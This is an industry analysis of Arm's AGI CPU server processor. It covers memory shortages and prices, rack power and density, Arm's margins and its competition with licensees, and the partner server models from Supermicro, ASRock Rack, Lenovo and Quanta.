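DRAM production has hardly grown. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was up 369% on a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers paid roughly four and a half times as much for each unit of memory, though part of that reflects a shift toward more expensive types such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM in AI accelerators. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of DDR5, so each wafer that memory makers switch to HBM takes a good deal of ordinary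 memory off the market. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Jul. 2026* (2026) cites this as one reason suppliers can keep raising server memory prices.

The largest buyers have protected themselves with long-term agreements. North American cloud companies finished negotiating multi-year contracts and then ordered more server modules, which was the main cause of the third quarter's price rise. Price caps in such contracts now cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Meta is big enough to get similar terms. But Arm also wants to sell to companies that lack the resources to design their own processor, and many of them are too small to get a multi-year memory contract. These smaller companies have to compete for the remaining memory at uncapped prices.

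More processors will make the memory shortage worse. 蘇 reports that cloud companies and server makers ordered extra memory in the fourth quarter because the supply of server CPUs had improved. In July, TrendForce estimated that the supply of server memory modules, measured in bits, would grow by 15% to 20% in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of server CPUs. If that is right, some of the processors that Arm, AMD and Intel ship next year will go into servers with less memory than their buyers wanted, or will wait for modules.

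DRAM prices should rise more slowly in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast increase of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, when Arm plans its first commercial deliveries, and smaller increases after that. Memory for the example server would then cost about $43,000 to $45,000. Compounded over the year, the forecasts put prices at the end of 2027 8% to 31% above their late-2026 level.

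TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives a more alarming forecast. It estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by half. That would mean these companies spend about 9% less in 2027 than in 2026 on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and processors. This seems unlikely given the construction now under way, so the forecast deserves some suspicion.

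Child cited estimates that wafer and memory capacity would grow by 70% to 100% in the expansion he expects in 2028 and 2029, with memory growing more than wafers.

Memory may no longer be Arm's biggest problem. By July, customers wanted more AGI CPUs than Arm had secured the capacity to make, so some of them were short of processors. They probably would not have asked for so many if they had expected to find no memory for them. Arm's customers are also a small part of the memory market. If an AGI CPU sold for $10,000 (an assumed price), $1 billion of sales would be 100,000 processors. Those would need 1.2 million modules, costing about $2 billion at the example's price. Memory makers sold nearly a hundred times that much DRAM in the third quarter alone, so the difficulty for a smaller customer is getting a share of that supply.

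### Who buys the memory

Arm can deliver an AGI CPU without buying any memory, because the memory modules plug into the motherboard. In the server market generally, cloud companies and server makers buy memory directly from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Meta, which designs its own boards and racks, very likely buys its own modules or tells its manufacturers which ones to use. A company that orders a finished server from Lenovo or Supermicro usually gets the memory with it, included in the price.

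Server makers pass the increases on to customers. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, that they were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that the memory shortage had tripled the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory. The server in the example would not have tripled in price, because the prices of its processors, board and power supplies have not risen as fast as the price of its memory. A server with several terabytes of memory would come closer to tripling. Buyers who order an AGI CPU server now for delivery in the spring should check whether the quoted price is fixed.

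Haas and Child were probably both talking about memory that other companies have to buy. Haas included memory among the things Arm has to secure, but he was answering an analyst who had asked, among other things, about "customers getting access to memory", and Child's remark in March was also about customers. Wang describes Arm as competing for memory capacity, which seems to give Arm a more direct part in buying it. Awad described Arm's partnership with Samsung as focused on memory, which could mean that Samsung checks its modules with the processor or that Arm helps its customers get an allocation.

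Arm can also choose its customers. Child said in July that Arm was "optimizing our customer mix and commercial terms". In November the company cited added supply and its customer mix as reasons it was more confident in its sales target, according to the Taiwanese report *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026). Arm did not explain what it meant by customer mix. A supplier short of chips has good reason to send them first to buyers who already have memory, since those buyers can install the chips at once and order more.

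### When one part is missing

Suppose a server maker plans 100 servers with two AGI CPUs each. It has all 200 processors but only 1,800 of the 2,400 memory modules it needs. It can finish 75 servers, and the other 50 processors, which it has already paid for, stay in a warehouse. Getting more processors from Arm would not help it finish the remaining servers.

If the board allows it, the maker could instead put nine modules beside each processor rather than 12. It would then ship all 100 servers, each with a quarter less memory and about a quarter less memory bandwidth. Arm sells the processor partly on its bandwidth per core, so the loss is significant and the customer might not accept it.

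Another option is to use smaller modules. Twenty-four 32-gigabyte modules fill every channel with half as much DRAM as 64-gigabyte ones. Server buyers have been moving to smaller modules, and memory makers have raised the share of them in their output. But a small module needs a circuit board, helper chips and testing time, just as a large one does. TrendForce lists component supply, packaging capacity and test capacity among the limits on server memory, so makers cannot simply turn the same DRAM into twice as many modules.

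An AGI CPU server can also use extra memory connected through its PCI Express lanes, using a standard called CXL. Some CXL products accept older DDR4 modules, which a large company may have left over from retired servers. CXL memory takes longer to access than the DDR5 modules it supplements.

The same arithmetic applies to network cards, power supplies and storage drives. Drives are also getting more expensive. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that flash memory contract prices will rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter. But buyers need to plan earliest for memory. The big suppliers began telling customers in May or June 2026 roughly how much memory they could have in 2027, more than half a year before Arm's first commercial deliveries. A buyer who started looking for modules only after Arm had confirmed a processor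 order in the autumn was limited to whatever supply remained.

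## What Arm sells and what it leaves to server makers

Arm sells the processors, not the full racks it showed at the March launch. In *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, Thompson asked what a buyer gets, and Haas answered, "Just the SoCs" (systems on a chip). Arm also offers a reference server design with a complete parts list, but other companies build, sell and support the servers and racks.

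Haas said Arm was "not securing memory at this point in time", so buyers have to find their own. He also said, a little confusingly, that Arm had based its sales forecast on secured capacity for "both memory and logic". He may have been counting memory that customers had arranged for themselves.

He did not explain why Arm stops at the chip. Arm gave a partial reason in October, when it said that companies building data centers should be free to choose their own technologies and partners. Money is probably another reason, because the memory in a server probably costs more than the processors, and a company selling complete servers would have to finance both. Selling servers would also put Arm in competition with Lenovo and Supermicro, which it needs as customers. Haas told Thompson that unsold stock, returned parts and failures in the field are already new problems for a company that has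 spent 35 years licensing designs.

Arm chooses many of the end customers itself. Awad said in CRN's *Arm Exec* that his team first decides which companies it wants to win and then looks for partners to support them. Resellers have little to do for now. Awad sees smaller businesses as possible buyers later, but he said they need more features built into the chip, which large customers do not want to pay for.

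### The reference server

Arm's reference server has a chassis 537 millimeters wide and 45 millimeters high, which fills one unit of height in an Open Rack v3 (ORv3) rack. ORv3 is an OCP standard for racks that hold equipment 21 inches wide, rather than the usual 19, and deliver power through a 48-volt metal bar. OCP calls the unit of height an open unit (OU). *Arm Releases First-Ever Silicon Product to Solve Agentic AI Challenges* (Hertz, 2026) misprints the server's height as "10U" (ten units) instead of 1OU (one open unit).

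Each of the two computers in the chassis has its own storage and a slot for a standard OCP network card. Ten dual-rotor fans cool the chassis, which can keep running if one rotor fails. The parts list in Arm's product brief specifies 64-gigabyte DDR5-8000 memory modules. Twelve of these give a processor 768 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 9% less than the maximum Arm advertises.

The design follows an OCP standard called DC-MHS (Data Center Modular Hardware System), which divides a server into parts with agreed shapes and connectors. The processor and memory sit on one board. A small separate module carries the baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip that lets operators monitor and restart the server remotely. A server maker can therefore use management modules and network cards it already buys for AMD and Intel machines.

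Arm says it designed the server to cool a 350-watt processor in a room at 40°C, although the AGI CPU's base rating is 300 watts. Arm also lists tests for vibration, humidity, and repeated heating and cooling. Customers receive the circuit diagrams, the board layout, electrical simulation models, firmware guides, and a list of memory, storage and network parts Arm has approved.

### From a reference design to a product

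A server maker could send Arm's layout files to a board factory, but most will change something. They might want two processors on one board, a 19-inch chassis or more room for accelerators. Memory and PCI Express signals run so fast that moving a connector by a few centimeters can cause errors. The maker therefore has to simulate the new layout, build prototypes and measure the signals again. A different chassis also changes the airflow, so the maker has to repeat the heat tests.

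Server makers also need firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and runs the BMC. Arm supplies reference versions built on the open-source projects EDK2 and OpenBMC. A maker can use these or license commercial firmware from AMI, an American firmware company that has worked with Arm on the chip. Either way, the maker has to adapt the code to its own board and then fix security faults for as long as customers use the server.

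The server maker also has to get the finished machine certified. Governments require tests for electrical safety and radio interference, and business customers usually want a guarantee that their operating system will work. Arm's reference server complies with SystemReady, Arm's standard for running ordinary operating systems without modification. Arm is also working with the Linux vendors Canonical, Red Hat and SUSE to certify server makers' production systems. A maker that changes the board or firmware cannot rely on the reference server's result alone.

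On launch day, Arm wrote that ASRock Rack, Lenovo and Supermicro were still "developing and validating" their production systems, and Awad wrote that commercial systems were available to order. Customers could therefore order machines in March that the makers had not finished testing.

If a server fails, the customer normally calls the company that sold it. That company works out whether the processor, the memory or the board is faulty, and sends a bad processor back to its supplier. Arm therefore needs people who can diagnose returned chips, but not technicians in every country where someone runs an AGI CPU.

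### Sixty processors in 36 kilowatts

Arm's air-cooled rack holds 30 of these servers, with 60 processors and 8,160 cores. At 300 watts each, the processors draw 18 kilowatts, half of the rack's 36 kilowatts.

Arm rates a whole server at 1,100 watts. The processors take 600 watts, and the other 500 go to memory, drives, network cards, fans and power conversion losses. Thirty servers draw 33 kilowatts, which leaves 3 kilowatts in the rack for network switches and anything else.

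This budget depends on keeping each processor at 300 watts. If each drew 350 watts, which the cooling allows, a server would need 1,200 watts and 30 servers would use all 36 kilowatts. Power limits the rack more than space does, since an ORv3 rack usually has room for more than 40 units. Many older data centers supply only 10 to 15 kilowatts per rack. At 15 kilowatts, a buyer could run 13 servers (26 processors) and would have less than a kilowatt left for switches.

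Hertz puts the memory in a full air-cooled rack at more than 180 terabytes, which is possible only with much larger modules than those on Arm's parts list. Sixty processors with twelve 64-gigabyte modules each would have 46 terabytes in total, while 256-gigabyte modules would give 184. At the late-2026 price estimated earlier, 46 terabytes costs about $1.2 million, and 184 would cost nearly $5 million even if larger modules cost no more per gigabyte.

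Arm claimed in March, based on an internal estimate, that such a rack would deliver more than twice the performance of a comparable rack of x86 servers, which use AMD or Intel processors. *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手*, a Chinese analysis by 彦秋 (2026), reports more specific figures that Arm gave in October. For the same power, a rack of AGI CPUs did 1.99 times as much work as a rack of AMD's EPYC 9755 processors on a selection of AI agent tasks. The ratio was about 1.7 for running agents' tools and 2.2 for databases and caches.

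By a rough calculation, each Arm core would have to do almost 1.4 times as much work as an AMD core to reach the claimed 1.99. The EPYC 9755 has 128 cores and a 500-watt rating. If the rest of a two-processor AMD server also drew 500 watts, 33 kilowatts would power 22 servers with 5,632 cores in total. Arm's rack has 45% more cores than that. Arm credits its memory bandwidth per core, which is plausible for some tasks but unlikely for all. The EPYC 9755 also dates from 2024. heise online noted in March that AMD planned to move to a 2nm processor with up to 256 cores this year, and buyers in 2027 will compare the AGI CPU with that processor.

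### Open designs and Meta's Yosemite V5

Arm also plans to publish the reference server through OCP, where anyone could study or copy it. A month after the launch, Ramirez (2026) described the server hardware specifications and firmware as contributions "in progress" in *From deployment to open standards*. In October Arm still referred to its "reference server work for OCP". Neither statement is an announcement that OCP has published the finished design. A delay in publication need not hold up the server makers, which can get the files directly from Arm. It matters more to a company that wants to examine the design before becoming a customer.

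Ramirez also listed several specifications for Arm servers in general. The Server Base System Architecture defines the hardware features that an operating system can rely on, and a companion document does the same for remote management. Arm is adding a framework for checking that servers comply. With common rules, a data center can run the same software on Arm servers from different makers, as it already can on x86 servers.

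Arm has already given OCP a specification for connecting chiplets from different companies, which Awad announced in *Arm Sets the Standard for Open, Converged AI Data Centers*. The specification is useful to companies designing chips, but nobody needs it to build an AGI CPU server.

Meta has its own design, Yosemite V5. The name goes back to Facebook's *Introducing Yosemite*, which described a chassis with four small server cards sharing one network connection. Each card could use up to 90 watts, including 65 for the processor, so one AGI CPU draws more power than three of those cards. Facebook designed the card's connector and the management system to work with processors from any supplier. If Yosemite V5 works the same way, Meta can add Arm's chip alongside AMD's and Intel's without designing a new rack for each.

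Arm describes Yosemite V5 as a rack-scale design, and presented its work on AGI CPU racks jointly with Meta at the October OCP summit. Yosemite V5 is probably the rack Haas meant in March, when he told Thompson that Meta would start with an air-cooled system much smaller than Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack of 256 Vera processors. Other buyers could benefit from Meta's design without copying it exactly, because Meta buys enough that suppliers will make the boards, power parts and chassis it needs, and smaller companies can then order the same parts.

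Arm also presented its Open Agentic Infrastructure Platform at the summit. The platform is a scheme for combining processors, accelerators, memory, networking and management, and whoever builds the system chooses each part. Buyers cannot order it as a product. Supermicro showed two liquid-cooled racks that fit the scheme, one for ORv3 and one for Open Rack Wide (ORW). ORW is a double-width rack standard that Meta introduced in October 2025, according to AMD (2025), which uses it for its own AI systems. Rebellions showed RebelServer, which pairs the AGI CPU with its Rebel100 accelerators.

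### Profit per chip

Arm is taking on manufacturing to earn more profit on each processor. In Child's example of a $1,000 chip, the royalty of $50 or $100 is almost all gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the product), because Arm has almost no direct costs. If Arm sells the chip itself, Child said, it keeps about $500 after paying for manufacturing.

The $500 figure is based on a gross margin of 50%, which the first AGI CPU will not reach. On its July call, Arm said it expected a first-generation margin in the high 30s or perhaps the low 40s. The table uses 38% and 42% to represent that range.

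| How Arm supplies a $1,000 chip | Arm's revenue | Arm's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Core design license | $50 | $50 |
| Compute subsystem | $100 | $100 |
| Finished chip, 38% margin | $1,000 | $380 |
| Finished chip, 42% margin | $1,000 | $420 |
| Finished chip, 50% margin (later target) | $1,000 | $500 |

Even at the lower margin, Arm earns almost four times as much per processor as it would from a compute subsystem. On $1 billion of chip sales, it would earn roughly $400 million in gross profit. To earn the same amount from subsystem royalties, Arm would need its customers to make about $4 billion worth of chips.

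Arm expects to reach 50% over a couple of years, mainly by taking over work from its ASIC partner. Haas had mentioned this partner in March, before the July call, when he told Thompson that Arm was working with "a back-end ASIC partner that helps secure the allocation" of TSMC's 3nm capacity. So the partner does more than design work, and it probably charges Arm a markup on the chips as well as an engineering fee.

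Arm has not published its costs, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Arm sells each processor for $1,000, and its partner spends $480 making it and charges Arm $600. Arm's gross margin is then 40%. If Arm placed the same orders itself and paid $480, the margin would rise to 52%. On $1 billion of sales, Arm would save $120 million, enough to employ 200 engineers for two years at $300,000 a year each.

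Arm would need many of those engineers. Their pay would mostly count as an operating expense, which gross margin excludes, so Arm's profit would improve by less than the change in gross margin implies. Arm would also risk losing the partner's help with TSMC. It could take over the physical design first and let the partner keep ordering wafers until Arm had enough standing with TSMC to get its own. The layout of the current chip is already finished, so most of the saving on design would come with the next chip.

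Rising costs could lower the margin. If the $600 cost in the example rose by 10%, the margin would drop from 40% to 34%, and Arm would have to charge $1,100 to return to 40%. Arm said in July that it was still working out how much price increases should affect what it charges. It promised more detail on margins with its third-quarter results, which are due in early 2027.

### Competing with licensees

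Arm now sells processors in competition with some of the companies that pay it royalties. TechCentral.ie's *Arm to compete with customers after launching AI chip* argues that Arm depends on its licensees more than they depend on Arm, and mentions a dispute that Arm largely lost in court. Qualcomm, one of the biggest licensees, accused Arm as early as 2024 of planning its own chips and complained that this would distort competition.

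Licensees have practical reasons to worry. A company that builds a $1,000 server chip from a compute subsystem owes Arm about $100, which Arm does not have to pay on its own chip. Arm also learns a lot about its customers' plans. Child told investors in March that Arm's market forecasts drew on "visibility into our customers' roadmaps", and that it tracked how many cores they intended to put in future chips. There is no sign that Arm has used this knowledge to design a competing product, but licensees have to trust that it won't. Arm could also keep its newest cores to itself for a while, though it did not do so with the AGI CPU, which uses the same subsystem that Microsoft licensed.

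Haas replies that the chip serves buyers who had no alternative. He told Thompson that SAP runs its database on Amazon's Graviton processors and also wants Arm servers on its own premises, but Amazon does not sell Graviton. He said he would be "perfectly fine" if Amazon never bought an AGI CPU. He also said that Google designs its own AI accelerators and still buys Nvidia's, so a company can be both a customer and a competitor.

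This is a good answer for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which don't sell their processors, but a weaker one for companies that do. In March, Haas supported his case by saying Qualcomm and MediaTek had no competing product. By July he was telling investors that Qualcomm planned to enter the market with an Arm-based processor, the Dragonfly C1000. He had also admitted to Thompson that Meta might not have asked Arm for a chip if other suppliers had existed.

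Haas's distinction between the AGI CPU and Nvidia's Vera has also become less clear. He said Nvidia built Vera to feed its graphics chips in liquid-cooled racks, while Arm's chip suited the air-cooled space elsewhere in a data center. But Nvidia also sells racks containing only Vera processors, and Arm's partners now show liquid-cooled AGI CPU racks. A company choosing processors to run AI agents could reasonably ask for quotes on both.

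Child accepts that some licensees may switch to buying chips. Meta was almost one of them. Haas said Meta was considering licensing a compute subsystem in mid-2025, then asked Arm to make the whole chip. On a hypothetical $1,000 processor, Arm would give up a possible $100 in royalties from Meta and get about $400 in gross profit.

The same figures show how much licensing business Arm could lose for each chip it sells without reducing its profit. At a 40% margin, one chip sold earns as much gross profit as royalties on four subsystem-based chips of the same price, or on eight that use only Arm's core design. The real limit is lower because selling chips adds operating costs. For the year to March 2031, Child forecasts $15 billion of chip revenue at a gross margin of at least 50%, and $10 billion from licensing and royalties at 99%. If the chip margin were exactly 50%, chips would earn $7.5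 billion of gross profit and licensing and royalties $9.9 billion, so most of Arm's gross profit would still come from its licensees.

Arm has kept developing products for its licensees. In September it launched the Neoverse CSS N4, a subsystem with up to 128 cores per die (Patrizio, 2026, *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*). Long contracts also give both sides some protection. Child said that existing agreements set the rates for 85% of the data center and networking royalties Arm expects over five years, which makes it harder for Arm to raise prices on a licensee it competes with. But these rates do not oblige licensees to make a particular number of chips. An unhappy licensee could keep its contract and build fewer Arm processors, although moving its software and engineers to another architecture would take years.

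## The servers from Supermicro, ASRock Rack, Lenovo and Quanta

Supermicro, ASRock Rack and Lenovo have each shown at least one server that uses the AGI CPU. Only the Supermicro models have production dates, the earliest between January and March 2027. Quanta, which Arm also lists as a lead partner, does not appear to have announced an AGI CPU server. As of early December 2026, none of the four companies seemed to be shipping AGI CPU servers in volume.

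The servers differ most in how tightly they pack the processors, which depends on the cooling. Fans are enough for one or two processors per unit of rack height. In a liquid-cooled server, pumps push coolant through metal plates on top of the processors, and the coolant usually passes the heat to the building's water circuit. Liquid cooling lets the processors sit much closer together, but it requires pipes that many older data centers lack.

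### Supermicro's air-cooled models

Supermicro, based in San Jose, California, designs its own motherboards and chassis and sells servers under its own brand. It also assembles complete racks, with cooling and power equipment, for customers who want them ready to install. It added AGI CPU servers to its range on 28 April (Supermicro, 2026). On 1 June, in time for the Computex trade show in Taipei, it presented five models (Supermicro, 2026).

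Three of the five use air cooling. The ARS-222H-NR is the general-purpose model, with two processors in a 2U chassis (a rack unit, or U, is about 44 millimeters of height) for ordinary 19-inch racks. It has room for eight drives and two graphics cards. In a June product brief, Supermicro (2026) fits 24 of these servers into a 48U rack, with 48 processors and 6,528 cores in total. That is a fifth fewer than in Arm's own air-cooled design, which needs the wider Open Rack. If each server draws the 1,100 watts that Arm allows for its two-processor machine, the rack needs about 26 kilowatts. The servers fill all 48 units, so the network switches must go elsewhere.

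The 5U ARS-522GP-NR is for AI accelerators and has two AGI CPUs and room for up to eight double-width cards. Nine of these servers fit in a rack, with 18 processors and 72 cards. The largest cards of this type use about 600 watts each, so 72 of them would draw 43 kilowatts, eight times as much as the processors. Few air-cooled rooms could power and cool such a rack.

Supermicro's *ARS-522GP-NR* page lists PCI Express 5.0 slots for the eight cards, although the AGI CPU supports version 6.0, which is twice as fast. Version 5.0 is enough for most of today's accelerator cards, but a buyer who plans to install faster cards later should ask about version 6.0 support. The server's expansion slots have 216 lanes in total, while two AGI CPUs provide at most 192, so some slots must share lanes through switch chips.

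The ARS-212HE-FNR has one processor in a 2U chassis only 574 millimeters deep. Supermicro sells it for edge sites, which are small installations close to users, such as a telephone company's local equipment room. Cabinets there are often shallow and may stand against a wall, so the connectors are at the front. The server holds up to two graphics cards and 3 terabytes of memory.

Supermicro's *ARS-212HE-FNR* page also lists support for processors of up to 420 watts, compared with the AGI CPU's base rating of 300. Arm describes 300 watts as a preset within an adjustable range, though its product page does not give the maximum. An operator with spare cooling may therefore be able to let the chip use more power and run faster for longer. Supermicro may also have set the higher limit to allow for a later processor. The accelerator server is limited to 300 watts per processor with air cooling,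 which leaves no room above the base rating.

### The liquid-cooled models

Each of the other two models has four nodes in one chassis, with two AGI CPUs per node, or eight in total. These servers draw power from a shared bar in the rack, and a buyer would normally order them by the rack.

The ARS-242TP-QNR-LCC is two open units high and fits an ORv3 rack. The ARS-142TP-QNR-LCC is one open unit high and fits the double-width Open Rack Wide (ORW). The ORW chassis is half as high but about twice as wide, so it packs the processors no more tightly than the ORv3 model. An ORW rack holds more processors mainly because it is bigger.

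Each node in either model has 24 memory slots, one per channel, and two drive bays. Neither model has room for large accelerator cards. These racks are for running ordinary software, such as the tools and databases that AI agents use, on a very large number of cores. A customer who also wants accelerators would put them in other racks and connect the racks over the network.

### Supermicro's dates

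The dates for all five models come from Arm, and Supermicro's own June announcement did not include any. In *Supermicro and Arm advance compute for the agentic AI era*, Ramachandran gave one target for sampling, when customers get a few units to test, and another for production, when Supermicro starts building units for sale.

| Model | Sampling | Production |
|---|---|---|
| 2U ARS-222H-NR and 5U ARS-522GP-NR | Q3 2026 | Q1 2027 |
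| Short-depth ARS-212HE-FNR | Q4 2026 | Q1 2027 |
| Both liquid-cooled models | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 |

Ramachandran described the 2U and 5U servers one after the other, then gave a single set of dates for "these platforms". He probably meant both, but he could have meant only the 5U server and others like it.

These are almost certainly calendar quarters. Ramachandran wrote in June that sampling in "Q3 '26" was still to come, but the third quarter of fiscal 2026 had already ended at both companies. Arm's ended in December 2025, and Supermicro's ended in March 2026 because its fiscal year closes on 30 June. He must have meant July to September 2026, and nothing suggests he used a different calendar for the other dates. The air-cooled servers are therefore due in production between January and March 2027, and the liquid-cooled ones between April and June.

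The air-cooled schedule has little slack. Arm expects to make its first commercial deliveries of the chip in the same January-to-March period. Supermicro then has to install the processors, test each server and ship it, which usually takes several weeks. If the processors arrived in March, many of the servers would reach customers in the spring.

The liquid-cooled models have one quarter between sampling and production, while the 2U and 5U servers have two. During sampling, customers run their own software on the machines and report faults, and the maker corrects the board or the firmware. Liquid-cooled racks have more to test, including pumps, hoses and the connectors that let a technician remove a server without spilling coolant. Supermicro has built many liquid-cooled racks for other processors, so one quarter may be enough, but a serious fault would push production into the second half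 of 2027.

At the OCP summit in October, three months before sampling was due to start, Arm displayed a liquid-cooled Supermicro chassis with four nodes. (The photo caption calls it "10U", probably a misprint for 1OU.) Arm also wrote that "production systems" were at the summit. According to the dates Arm published in June, no Supermicro model was due to be in production by October, so for these servers the phrase can only mean designs that are close to final.

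### The 336-processor rack

The ORW rack is the largest AGI CPU system announced so far. It holds 42 of the one-unit chassis, each with four nodes of two processors. This gives it 168 nodes and 336 processors, or 45,696 cores at 136 per processor.

At 300 watts each, the processors draw 100.8 kilowatts. Awad described the design in March as a 200-kilowatt rack, so about half the power is for memory, drives, network cards, any remaining fans and conversion losses. If each node used 1,100 watts, like Arm's air-cooled server, the 168 nodes would draw 185 kilowatts. The real figure is probably a little lower, because liquid-cooled servers use less power for fans. The rack needs 4,032 memory modules to fill every channel, which would cost about $6.9 million at the late-2026 price estimated earlier.

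ServeTheHome reported that Arm showed a 200-kilowatt rack at the launch but said the actual power density was closer to 100 kilowatts. Arm may have been counting only the processors, or it may have divided the rack's power by two because an ORW rack takes up about as much floor as two ordinary ones. Either calculation would give roughly 100 kilowatts. But a data center that supplied only that much could not run the rack at full load, since the processors alone would use all of it.

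Liquid cooling saves floor space here, but hardly any power. The 200-kilowatt liquid-cooled rack has a budget of 595 watts per processor, and Arm's 36-kilowatt air-cooled rack has 600. A hall with one megawatt for servers could run five of the liquid-cooled racks, with 1,680 processors, or 27 of the air-cooled ones, with 1,620. The five liquid-cooled racks would take up about as much floor space as ten ordinary ones. For a company with plenty of space and no coolant pipes, the air-cooled racks would be the simpler choice.

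Supermicro lists a 48-volt direct-current feed for the nodes. At that voltage, supplying 200 kilowatts requires a current of more than 4,000 amperes, which needs thick copper bars and carefully made connections. Buyers need to plan the electrical work along with the pipes, and both can take longer than building the servers.

### Why the ORv3 rack has 168, 152 or 128 processors

Arm and Supermicro have given different processor counts for the smaller liquid-cooled rack. In June, Ramachandran wrote that it could hold up to 168 processors, and Supermicro's product brief already included a version with 128. Arm described the 128-processor version in October.

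All the figures are consistent with the same server. Each chassis holds eight processors, so the number of processors in a rack depends only on how many chassis it holds.

| Where the figure appears | Chassis | Rack height used | Processors | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran, June | 21 | 42 units | 168 | 22,848 |
| Supermicro's announcement, June | 19 | 38 units | 152 | 20,672 |
| Supermicro's product brief, June; Arm, October | 16 | 32 units | 128 | 17,408 |

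Supermicro's brief introduces another error by listing 128 processors but 26,112 cores for this rack. The correct number of cores for 128 processors is 17,408. It would take 192 processors to provide 26,112 cores, and the 24 chassis needed to hold them would fill all 48 units of the rack. Someone probably calculated the cores for a full rack and the processors for a realistic one.

A rack completely filled with ORv3 servers is unlikely to work, because they normally get their power from separate shelves in the rack, which convert the building's supply to 48 volts. A liquid-cooled rack may also need space for pumps and a heat exchanger. Supermicro's 16-chassis configuration leaves 16 units for such equipment. Its 19-inch servers contain their own power supplies, so 24 of them can fill a 48U rack.

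Power draw may also explain the number. At 1,100 watts per node, 16 chassis draw about 70 kilowatts and 21 draw about 92. A buyer should plan for 128 processors, because this is the most recent figure and the only one with a full rack configuration. A rack may still hold up to 168 if the power equipment sits outside it.

Arm's product page lists the 152-processor version as an ORW rack, but Supermicro lists the same server for ORv3. Supermicro is more likely to be right because it makes the server.

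### ASRock Rack

ASRock Rack is a much smaller company from Taipei. It grew out of ASRock, a maker of motherboards for personal computers, and has sold server hardware since 2013. It sells complete servers, and also motherboards to companies that build their own machines.

On the day Arm launched the chip, ASRock Rack (2026) announced a motherboard, the ARMD12M3, and a server, the 2OU2N-ARM. The motherboard takes one AGI CPU and fits a standard 19-inch chassis. A small server builder could buy it and avoid most of the board design that makes a new processor expensive to adopt. The server holds two of these boards as separate nodes and fits an ORv3 rack. It is two open units high, so it has half the density of Arm's reference server.

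ASRock Rack's third product at Computex, the 1U4E1S-ARM, puts the same motherboard in a 1U chassis for ordinary racks. According to ServeTheHome's *ASRock Rack Had One of the First Arm AGI Servers*, the board has one memory slot per channel, and the server makes about 80 of the processor's 96 PCI Express lanes available to cards and drives. ASRock Rack had not yet listed the server on its website, and ServeTheHome presumed the company was mostly waiting for TSMC to make more processors.

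ASRock Rack formally announced the 1U4E1S-ARM server in late October. ServerNews' *ASRock Rack выпустила сервер 1U4E1S-ARM на платформе Arm AGI* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives a full specification, including eight fans and a room temperature of 10 to 35°C, but no price or delivery date. Its headline describes the server as "released", but the article describes only an announcement.

ASRock Rack changed the server's power supplies between the two events, from two 800-watt units in June to two 1,000-watt units now. Each supply backs up the other, so either must be able to run the whole server alone. ASRock Rack may have found that 800 watts left too little power for expansion cards.

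ServerNews also lists a maximum of 6 terabytes of memory in 12 slots for the ASRock Rack server, which would require 512-gigabyte modules. Supermicro lists 3 terabytes for the same number of slots. Arm's limit for the processor is also 6 terabytes with two modules per channel, so ASRock Rack may have copied the figure from the chip's specification. Buyers who need more than 3 terabytes may want to ask ASRock Rack which modules it has tested.

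Forty of these 1U servers would hold 40 processors, compared with 60 in Arm's air-cooled rack. The difference would not matter in many older buildings, because a 15-kilowatt supply can run only about 26 processors.

ASRock Rack has not published sampling or production dates for any of its three products. In March it asked customers to contact it for "availability schedules", so it may give dates privately. It has done engineering work for the chip, including a board used in two servers. But it has less buying power than Supermicro or Lenovo, which could put it at a disadvantage if Arm has to ration processors.

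### Lenovo

Lenovo, the world's largest maker of personal computers, also has a large server business. Its AGI CPU server, the HR650a V3, is for cloud providers, which order in bulk and often want their own configurations. Lenovo sells other, standard models to companies of all sizes.

The HR650a V3 is a 2U server with two processors and 24 memory slots, much like Supermicro's general-purpose model. Lenovo's *Advancing AI Infrastructure with Arm* (2026) describes one version with up to 24 solid-state drives and another with six slots for accelerators and network cards. The drives would need about 96 PCI Express lanes, as would the six slots, which is probably why Lenovo offers them as alternatives. Memory runs at DDR5-8000, a little below the processor's maximum.

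Jack Chen, the Lenovo product manager who wrote the article, calls the server "Arm-co-developed". Lenovo may have started from Arm's second reference design, which is for a two-processor 2U server in a 19-inch rack. Neither company has explained how they divided the work.

Lenovo showed the server at Computex and planned to have the first samples ready in the second half of 2026. But it has not committed to production. Chen wrote that "future development and production readiness" would depend on customer interest and the market, and he repeatedly described the server as something for customers to evaluate. In March, however, Awad had said that Lenovo's commercial systems were available to order.

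Lenovo has designed a server and shown it in public, but customers cannot count on being able to buy one. Lenovo would want large orders before paying for certification, spare parts and years of firmware updates, and cloud providers are the customers most likely to place them. Lenovo has published nothing to suggest that the HR650a V3 will be in its normal catalog, although Arm's product page calls the server "enterprise-class".

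### Quanta

Quanta builds laptops for well-known brands and servers for the largest cloud companies. Most of these cloud companies specify the server design or develop it with Quanta, and the machines don't carry Quanta's logo. Quanta also sells standard server models through its QCT business.

Neither Quanta nor QCT seems to have shown an AGI CPU server since Arm named Quanta as a lead partner in March. On launch day, Awad did not include Quanta when he listed the companies with systems available to order. Quanta is also the only one of the four companies without a statement in Arm's partner collection, and Arm's product page lists no Quanta server.

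QCT (2026) also issued a release for Computex about servers with AMD processors and accelerators. In July, QCT (2026) announced a new generation of servers for AMD's EPYC 9006 processors and promoted them for AI agents, the same work Arm intends for the AGI CPU.

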